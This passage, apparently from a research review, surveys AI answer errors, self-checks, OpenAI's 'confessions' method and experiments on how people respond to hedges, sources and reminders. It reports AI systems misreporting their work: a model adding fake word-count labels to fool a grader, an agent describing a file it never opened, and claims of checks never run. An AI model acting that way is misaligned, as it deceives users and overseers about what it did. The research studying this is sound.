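| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |
| They disagree | 320 | 160 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 86% |

An answer from one assistant has an 80% chance of being right. If an independent assistant agrees, the chance rises to 94%, but if the second assistant shares errors with the first, its agreement raises the chance only to 86%. An assistant with shared errors also exposes only 80 of the first assistant's 200 errors, compared with 160 for an independent one.

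Errors are especially likely to overlap when the second opinion comes from the same model. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school maths problems. A single answer was wrong 23.3% of the time, and two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, reduced this to 17.0%. Taking the most common of nine separate answers reduced it further, to 11.8%. But if the nine answers had been independent, a majority would have been right on all but about 4% of the problems. A model that gets a problem wrong once tends to get it wrong again. Models from different developers presumably share fewer errors than copies of one model.

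A second model is more useful when it has a source to check against, because it then has to judge only whether the source supports the claim. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) tested this in *VERDI* at Indeed, a recruitment website, by having a model check AI-generated text against documents such as job adverts and CVs. When GPT-4.1-mini gave one overall verdict on whether attributions were accurate, it was wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% when the prompt made it list the claims and check each one in a single call. On some other checks, the stricter procedure agreed less often with the human labels. Qi and colleagues blame outdated labels, and a review confirmed that 67 labels were outdated.

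The researchers also looked for signs that a verdict was unreliable, such as reasoning that contradicted the verdict or quotations that weren't in the document. For the attribution check, a score built from these signs had an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.632 for the model's stated confidence. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, sending the most doubtful 17.6% of attribution verdicts to a person would have caught 71% of the errors, about four times as many as a random selection. The researchers used the threshold that worked best on their data, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on other data. The score was useless for detecting overpromising, which doesn't involve comparing a claim with a document.

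### Reports of checks that never happened

All of these checks can help only if they are actually carried out, but a model can write "I verified this" without verifying anything, which is a confident error about its own work. 84EM's developer added a hook because Claude Code had described a template it never opened. VeriFact-CoT produces such claims by design, since its citations imply a search that the model only simulated.

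*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example in which a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted. OpenAI treats this as an attempt to trick the grader. A user who trusted the labels would have had no reason to count the words.

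Asking a model how it behaves is a poor way to find out. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did, and found a correlation of 0.04 when it asked them directly. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general raised the correlation to 0.16. The models were predicting from descriptions of situations, so a model might be more accurate about a task it has just finished. Even so, a record of the files an agent opened and the commands it ran is much better evidence than its own summary.

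### Confessions

As a remedy, OpenAI proposes training the model to report on itself separately. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it for a "confession", which lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. In the letter example, the confession stated that the sentences did not have the required word counts.

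The method relies on scoring the main answer and the confession separately during training, with a separate judge scoring the confession only for honesty. Suppose a model cheats on a test and earns 1 point for its answer. It keeps that point whether or not it admits to cheating, but it earns a second point only if it admits it. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line, except that the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

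OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would have failed to confess about 11% of its violations if it had misbehaved in 40% of cases, but 44% if it had misbehaved in only 10%. A user therefore can't work out from the 4.4% figure how much to trust a confession that reports no problems.

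In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge that the model could learn to fool. The true quality of the main answers fell as the model exploited the judge's weaknesses, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it admitted to nearly 100% of its violations. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used little computing power and data. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that models' disclosure of failures was unstable under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs. This is a reason for caution about larger training runs.

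Models' admissions can also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about bad habits they had not been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to inventing citations in 8 of 40 answers, while two Qwen models each confessed once. Some of Llama's confessions might have been accurate, since models invent citations without special training, but Llama also confessed at similar rates to three other traits, including self-promotion.

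Confessions work best when the model has some record of what it did wrong, such as a count it never made or a test it skipped. Almost all the misses in OpenAI's experiments came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected. If a model gives the wrong date for a treaty and has no indication that the date is wrong, its confession won't report the error, so a user still needs a source to catch it.

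## Experiments on people shown uncertainty statements

An accurate confidence score does not help a user who misreads or ignores it. In the formula for surviving errors, *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*), an uncertainty statement should raise *c*, the chance that the user checks a wrong answer. Experiments on people can show whether it does. The most useful ones count accepted wrong answers and accepted right answers separately, because a warning that made people distrust every answer would also reduce overreliance.

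### What people infer from ordinary answers

Users often have only an assistant's explanation to go on when judging its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 122 people could judge answers from such explanations. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50–63% right.

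The participants never saw the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its answer. The researchers used two measures to compare this confidence with the participants' estimates. The calibration gap is the calibration error of the participants' estimates minus that of the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is the AUC of the model's confidence minus that of the participants' estimates.

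| Model and measure | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

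With ordinary wording, GPT-3.5 had a calibration gap of 0.160 and a discrimination gap of 0.162. People's errors on the exam questions were mostly overestimates of the model's accuracy. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap was only 0.024, but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three, at 0.188. Participants' estimates there were almost as well calibrated as the model's own probabilities, but they could barely tell which answers were wrong. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not noticeably better at telling which answers were wrong.

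Another 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made participants more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version.

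### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The table's figures for matched wording come from the same 179 participants. Steyvers and colleagues had prompted the models to sound "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" regardless of their internal confidence. They then simulated a more honest assistant by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match for internal confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

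This cut GPT-3.5's calibration gap from 0.160 to 0.046 and its discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's improvement was a little over half of that in the table, with a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations in a more or less certain tone, produced similar gains.

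Matched wording did not make people's final answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer, and they picked the AI's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. These figures imply that participants accepted roughly 78% of the AI's wrong answers and 86% of its right ones.

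The participants could recognise doubtful answers more easily, but they had no better answers to replace them with. Li and Steyvers' model predicts this for people who know almost nothing about a subject.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes/no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group worked without AI, while the others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them right and four wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges, another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and a third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The hedges appeared on a random half of the answers, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong.

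| Result | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. The group without AI was the most accurate, though this AI was wrong half the time, far more often than a good assistant should be.

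In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also split the results by whether the AI was right. They reported participants' accuracy, but on a yes/no question, accepting a wrong answer from the AI is the same as getting the question wrong.

| Group | Wrong answers accepted, no hedge | Wrong answers accepted, hedge | Right answers accepted, no hedge | Right answers accepted, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
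| No hedges | 67.0% | – | 88.5% | – |
| First-person hedges | 56.4% | 48.0% | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | 67.2% | 52.0% | 94.8% | 83.1% |

An impersonal hedge had a larger effect than a first-person one on the answer it accompanied, but that included a larger drop in people's acceptance of right answers. The first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people warier of the whole system. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future and more often attributed the hedges to the AI's own limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group). The impersonal group more often attributed them to hard questions or conflicting information.

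Hedges prompted some checking. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. But seeing an AI answer reduced searching far more than a hedge increased it. People without AI used a web search for 92.9% of their answers, compared with 19.1% in the group that saw AI answers with no hedges. Even with a hedge, people accepted about half of the wrong answers.

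### Confident, plain and hedged phrases

Most AI answers have neither a hedge nor a claim of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people treat these plain answers as confident ones. They showed 25 people 106 trivia questions, each with only the opening words of an AI's response, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". The participants then decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time after either a confident phrase or a plain one such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

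The responses in this experiment contained no answers, so it measured how people interpreted the phrases, not whether they reached correct answers. The questions were about obscure capital cities, so participants had little besides the phrases to rely on. Hedges had a much weaker effect in Kim and colleagues' study, where people saw complete answers with explanations and links.

Zhou and colleagues then had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds with full answers, half of them wrong, and gave players feedback after each round. A player gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking it up. In one version of the game, right answers always came with confident phrases and wrong ones with hedges. In an overconfident version, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds came with confident phrases, and in the remaining 30 rounds the phrases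 correctly signaled whether the answers were right.

Players scored worse in the overconfident rounds, as expected, but they also scored worse in the later, accurate rounds. Presumably some players had stopped trusting confident phrases that were now reliable. In an underconfident version, hedges on five right answers also lowered scores in the affected part of the game. The groups were small. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of players to remove people who weren't trying, so the remaining players probably used the phrases better than most people would.

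Real models were much less reliable than the accurate version of the game. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and found that only 53% of answers with confident phrases were right, compared with 32% of hedged answers. A player who relied on every confident answer from these models would gain an average of 0.06 points per answer. The researchers also found that, in the human ratings developers use to train models, raters tended to mark down text that expressed uncertainty. Training on such ratings could teach a model to sound sure.

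### Marks on words, arguments and whole answers

Detailed uncertainty marks might show users which part of an answer is doubtful, which a single hedge doesn't do, but they can also change behaviour in unexpected ways. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three uncertainty displays with a version that showed no uncertainty. The 192 participants, 48 in each group, all had degrees and experience with AI models, but none had a medical job. They answered eight yes/no medical questions with the help of prepared GPT-4o mini responses, half of which were wrong. They could open the links in each response or use a search panel.

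The displays worked as follows:

- **Whole answer:** a bar showed one uncertainty score, which the model had stated itself.
- **Arguments:** a diagram connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- **Words:** a red background marked uncertain words, with a darker red for higher uncertainty. Participants could see a word's exact score or hide the marks below a chosen level.

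| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 82.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 55.1% | 76.6% | 61.7% |
| Arguments | 51.9% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| Words | 57.3% | 88.6% | 64.8% |

(The paper also gives a second set of acceptance rates, which differ from these by up to 4.5 points.)

Marks on words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Acceptance rose by about the same amount for wrong answers as for right ones, so the marks did not help people tell them apart. None of the displays significantly changed final accuracy. Some participants said the red words guided their attention, while others found them distracting.

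Part of the problem may be that the marks measured uncertainty about the choice of word, not about the claim. The researchers calculated a word's uncertainty from the probability the model gave it, so a word with a 90% probability scored 10%. But a model can give "large" and "big" similar probabilities when the claim itself is not in doubt, and it can give a false dose a high probability. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on words give local reassurance, meaning that a reader who sees only a few red words may take the rest to be safe.

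The effect on agreement was small and only just significant, so the experiment needs repeating. Besides their level of detail, the displays differed in format (one used colours, one a bar and one a diagram), and the word scores came from a different method than the others. The experiment therefore compares three complete designs, and a different way of marking words might not raise agreement.

### When a warning replaces a check

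The argument diagram did not change how often participants agreed with the AI, but it reduced how often they consulted other sources. Participants who saw the diagram opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported relying on the AI's response more often. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information.

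A diagram with scores and counterarguments can look like the result of a check, so someone deciding whether to trust the answer may feel that opening a source would repeat work already done. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one AI user took a high-confidence label to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

However, the scores came from the model that wrote the answer, so they aren't an outside check. The display is useful alongside source checking but is a poor replacement for it. Suppose that it marks 30 of 100 wrong answers as doubtful. A user who rejects those 30 and opens no sources misses the other 70. If the user also opened sources for half of the unmarked answers and found 60% of the errors there, the total caught would rise from 30 to 51.

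Villavicencio and colleagues' results don't show that the lost checks did any harm. People shown the argument diagram accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no display. With the diagram, people searched the web on 33.9% of questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. The 33.9% is almost the same as the overall search rate with no display, so most of the missing searches would probably have confirmed right answers. The paper's separate figures for link clicks don't fit its overall rate, so it is hard to tell whether the same was true of links. The arguments themselves, rather than the uncertainty scores, may have made people feel they had seen enough.

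### Confidence labels in chatbots

Commercial chatbots could show confidence more simply, as a label or percentage under each answer. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested this on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug, for example, gave the starting dose as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

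Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw a high- or low-confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They didn't have to act on the answer, so the study can't show whether the indicators changed agreement or final accuracy.

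The indicators had small effects. Among people who saw some statement of confidence, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. The average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. A low-confidence statement therefore lowered ratings about as much as an actual error did, and it lowered them by similar amounts for right and wrong answers.

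The format of the confidence statement mattered little. Plain labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages before participants learned whether the answer was right, but the differences disappeared afterwards. Among people who saw a confidence statement, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. On average, the fall was larger when the chatbot had expressed high confidence.

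The effects may be weak partly because people disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. If a chatbot put "85%" under a drug dose, a patient could conclude that the dose had a 15% chance of being wrong, or that the dose was right and some minor detail was wrong. A label such as "85% likely to be right" would rule out some of these readings.

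### When a hedge helps

A hedge that makes people more cautious can prevent overreliance and cause underreliance at the same time. Warren and colleagues mention a trial in which highlighting uncertain text had both effects. The balance between the two depends largely on which answers are hedged. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users accept 90% of unhedged answers and 60% of hedged ones, whether right or wrong.

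| Where the hedges fall (invented figures) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 90 | 90 |
| All 1,000 answers | 60 | 360 |
| 200 answers at random, 20 of them wrong | 84 | 144 |
| 200 weaker answers, 70 of them wrong | 69 | 129 |

Hedging every answer stops users from accepting 30 wrong answers but makes them reject another 270 right ones, or nine for every error avoided. Hedging at random avoids fewer errors at the same ratio. Hedging the weaker answers avoids 21 errors and loses 39 right answers, fewer than two for every error avoided. Users respond to each hedge the same way in all three cases, so the improvement comes entirely from how well the hedges separate wrong answers from right ones.

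The general condition is simple. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that get a hedge and *r* the share of right answers that do. Let *g* be how much a hedge lowers acceptance of a wrong answer and *l* how much it lowers acceptance of a right one. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, hedging helps when:

**w / r > ((1 − e) × l) / (e × g)**

Random hedges, for which *w* and *r* are equal, could help in Kim and colleagues' experiment because half of the answers were wrong and the hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. From their figures, *g* was 8.4 points and *l* was 3.0 for first-person hedges, compared with 15.2 and 11.7 for impersonal hedges. If people responded in the same way to an assistant that was wrong only 10% of the time, then to help, first-person hedges would have to appear on wrong answers at least 3.2 times as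 often as on right ones, and impersonal hedges at least 6.9 times as often.

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested fell well short of that. The published rates imply that the models hedged about 17% of their wrong answers and 10% of their right ones, a ratio of about 1.7. Those models are old and were wrong more than half the time on the test, so current assistants could do better. But an assistant that makes fewer errors also needs to hedge more selectively, because it has many more right answers that it could hedge unnecessarily.

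The condition changes when one mistake does more harm than the other. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio falls to a tenth, and even a hedge on every answer could be worthwhile. This is plausible for a drug dose, especially if a doubtful user looks up the dose instead of rejecting the answer, because a needless hedge then takes only the time needed to check.

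Short experiments can't show how soon people would stop noticing hedges if every answer had one. Kim and colleagues' participants saw only four hedges in about 20 minutes.

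## Experiments on people given sources, explanations or prompts to check

Users who see a hedge learn only that an answer may be wrong. Designers add sources, retrieved passages and explanations to give users something to compare the answer with, and reminders, delays and rewards to get them to check. In the formula for surviving errors, *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*), good supporting material should mainly raise *d*, the chance that a check finds the error, while a prompt to check should mainly raise *c*, the chance that the user checks a wrong answer.

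Few experiments measure whether people check an AI's answers separately from whether they rely on them. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether people checked its answers. If a study reports only how many wrong answers people accepted, readers can't tell whether a new design led more people to check or helped the same people check better.

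### Sources and explanations

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw prepared answers from an AI called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer appeared either alone or with an explanation supporting it, three links, or both. The links were real and mostly accurate.

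| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

When participants saw answers without sources or explanations, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Adding sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6, so participants then accepted more right answers than wrong ones. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

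Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed an error. When a wrong answer came alone, participants wanted to ask one 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

Participants opened at least one link on only 26% of the questions that had links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. When the AI was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more often. Even people who opened a mostly accurate source accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. The figures also imply that when people rejected a wrong answer, they had opened no link in about two thirds of cases.

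The best format depends on how often the AI is wrong. People caught the most errors when they had sources alone, but they accepted more right answers when they also had an explanation. If acceptance rates stayed the same, sources alone would lead to more right final answers only if the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, that threshold would fall to about 7%. These figures are rough because acceptance rates would probably change with a more accurate AI, but a medical assistant and a trivia assistant might need different formats.

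Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's people, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, so the topics may explain some of the gap.

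### Full texts, passages and AI explanations

Many of Kim and colleagues' participants never looked at the sources. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) screened out people who didn't open the material provided, so their experiment mainly measures *d*.

In one experiment, 162 people judged details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, chosen by an ordinary search method. The last group saw an AI-written explanation. The error-detection and rejection rates below are estimates from the published averages.

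| Material | Time per answer | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers detected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, but people with the AI explanation missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy was similar because they accepted nearly all the right answers, which were more common. They trusted the AI that had extracted the details more than the other groups did, and they were just as confident in their judgements.

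This was a harsh test of AI explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Although it sometimes pointed out an error anyway, it usually argued for the answer instead of checking it. The result is good evidence against using a one-sided justification as a check. It doesn't show what would happen with an explanation that gave the case for and against each answer.

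Retrieved passages have a different weakness, since they can omit the part of the article that matters. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple details, such as a location, from answers that combined several parts of the article. The type of material made no significant difference to accuracy on simple details. On the combined answers, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation, and somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though the difference from passages could be due to chance. A sensible design might show the passages first and keep the whole article one click away.

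### Error verifiability

An explanation can be accurate and well written without helping a reader notice that the answer is wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of this called error verifiability. A reader first judges an answer without its justification, which sorts answers into four groups: wrong answers that the reader took for right, wrong answers that the reader recognised, right answers that the reader took for wrong, and right answers that the reader recognised. The measure then uses judgements made with the justification in view:

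**error verifiability = (w₁ + w₂ + r₁ + r₂) / 4**

Here *w₁* and *w₂* are the shares of correct judgements in the two groups of wrong answers, and *r₁* and *r₂* are the shares in the two groups of right answers. If those shares are 40%, 80%, 60% and 100%, verifiability is 0.7. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time judges 90% of the answers correctly but scores 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing.

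Most of the readers in the study were small AI models. To see whether they could stand in for people, the researchers compared them with 19 students on 40 competition maths problems. Agreement was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them, so the justifications didn't improve their accuracy. The researchers made no such comparison for factual questions, so those results need more caution.

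More accurate models did not produce more verifiable justifications. Training one small model, Tulu3.1-8B, raised its accuracy on school maths by 56 percentage points, but verifiability barely changed. Errors became harder to see during the stage that teaches a model to write responses people prefer. Among wrong answers that had looked right without a justification, the share that readers caught with the justification fell from 72% to 60%. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores.

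Zhu and colleagues then rewrote justifications from three small models without changing the answers. The original scores were 0.73–0.78 on maths and 0.63–0.69 on factual questions.

| Rewrite | Change in maths | Change on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps, formal wording or simpler wording | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Doubts added after comparison with other attempts at the question | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
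| Marks on claims that a stronger model disputed | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Changing only the style had mixed effects, and all three styles made errors in school maths harder to judge. Comparing an answer with other attempts worked in maths, where a slip in one calculation often produces a visible disagreement. On factual questions, this comparison didn't work reliably, but a fact-check by Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The fact-check has limited practical value, since a user with access to the stronger model could often ask it the question directly.

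The researchers also ranked responses by the model's confidence and hedged the least confident ones, rewriting them to sound unsure. They varied the share they hedged from none to all. If the model's confidence identified the errors, hedging only some responses should have worked best. In most cases, hedging all or none of them worked best instead, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

This doesn't mean an assistant should hedge everything. These models' confidence predicted their errors poorly, and the measure gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so when errors are rare it understates the harm of casting doubt on right answers.

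### Reminders and marks

Chatbots can easily show a reminder to check under every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared such a reminder with two more demanding designs. Each of the 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw prepared advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers.

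The advice came in four versions. One was plain, and another ended with a reminder to verify the information. A third marked words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between that and about 61%. The last, called an implicit answer, gave the reasoning but left participants to work out the answer it supported. The table includes only logic questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

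| Advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| Uncertain words marked | 38% | 52% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 58% |

All three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, though the result for the reminder was borderline. Marked words and implicit answers also reduced reliance on right advice, but those reductions could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. None of the designs significantly changed the share of correct final answers. Across all groups, 36.0% of answers were correct before the advice and 46.1% after it. The share could have reached 62.1% if participants had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

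The reminder's success is hard to interpret. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they couldn't verify anything in the ordinary sense. The reminder may have made them reread the question or take their first answer more seriously. It also didn't significantly improve that ratio on the jars, and one borderline success among several designs and measures is weak evidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students followed its diagnostic advice. They consider information about where a particular AI tends to fail more promising than a general warning.

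Marking uncertain words in red made people less likely to follow the advice in Bo and colleagues' experiment, but red marks raised agreement with the AI in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. One possible reason is that Bo and colleagues' participants had already given their own answer, and a red word in the advice may have given them a reason to keep it. Someone who hasn't yet answered has no earlier answer to keep.

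Marks can help more when they identify actual mistakes and not just unlikely words. In an experiment by MIT and the consulting company Accenture, business researchers used ChatGPT's text to write two company profiles. Chakraborty (2024), Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, reports 140 participants in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. One group saw orange marks on statements that might be untrue and a blue list of details missing from the text. Another also saw purple marks on text that matched the prompt and trusted sources. A control group saw no marks.

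According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the control group missed 31% more errors than the others on the first profile and 10% more on the second. The article doesn't give the underlying counts, so 31% more could mean 13 missed errors instead of 10, or 65 instead of 50. The control group found 17% of omissions, compared with 54% for the group with orange and blue marks and 48% for the group with all three colours. The extra purple marks took time to read but didn't help people find more omissions.

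These figures show how people respond to a very good checking tool, but no such tool existed, so the researchers placed the marks using software and human judgement. A real system would miss some errors and flag some true statements, and users might learn to ignore it. Even with a list of what was missing, participants dealt with only about half of the omissions. Their final profiles were 60–80% identical to ChatGPT's text.

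### Cognitive forcing

Users can easily skip a reminder to check an AI's answer, so cognitive forcing builds a pause into the task. A system might require users to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, make them wait for the AI's answer, or show it only on request. The idea is that people who have started thinking about a problem are less likely to accept an answer because it looks finished.

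In 2021, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, Buçinca and colleagues tested methods that push people to think before accepting an AI's suggestions about nutrition, and found that they could reduce overreliance. Zhu and colleagues summarise the wider evidence less favourably, saying that such methods reduce overreliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. This can happen if people become more sceptical of all AI advice, because they then reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

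In Bo and colleagues' experiment on advice from language models, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, yet the group given plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answer. Every group had to answer first, so the experiment can't show how much doing so helped. The researchers think people who see the advice from the start may rely on it even more. Answering first also doesn't alert people to a wrong suggestion that matches their own answer. On the logic questions, the first answer matched the advice, right or wrong, in about 13% of cases.

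The implicit answer added a second layer of forcing, since participants had to finish the reasoning themselves. On the jars, this made people rely less on bad advice, but they no longer relied on good advice more often than on bad. With plain advice, people moved at least halfway towards 80% of the good suggestions and 61% of the bad ones. With implicit answers, both figures were 45%. Some participants may have decided that the sum wasn't worth doing. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, people given implicit answers also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw plain advice, so longer engagement doesn't necessarily mean better checking.

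Forcing is most likely to help when users have a reasonable chance of working out the answer themselves. An accountant who estimates a tax bill before seeing the AI's figure will notice if that figure is ten times too high. Someone who has never heard of a drug has no useful basis for estimating a dose, and their guess could be worse than the AI's answer. MIDAS advises researchers to write down their own view before consulting an AI, which is a voluntary form of forcing and suits people who already know their field.

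### Incentives and feedback

People in experiments might accept wrong answers simply because they have little reason to care. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question of this type asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which people can check without an outside source.

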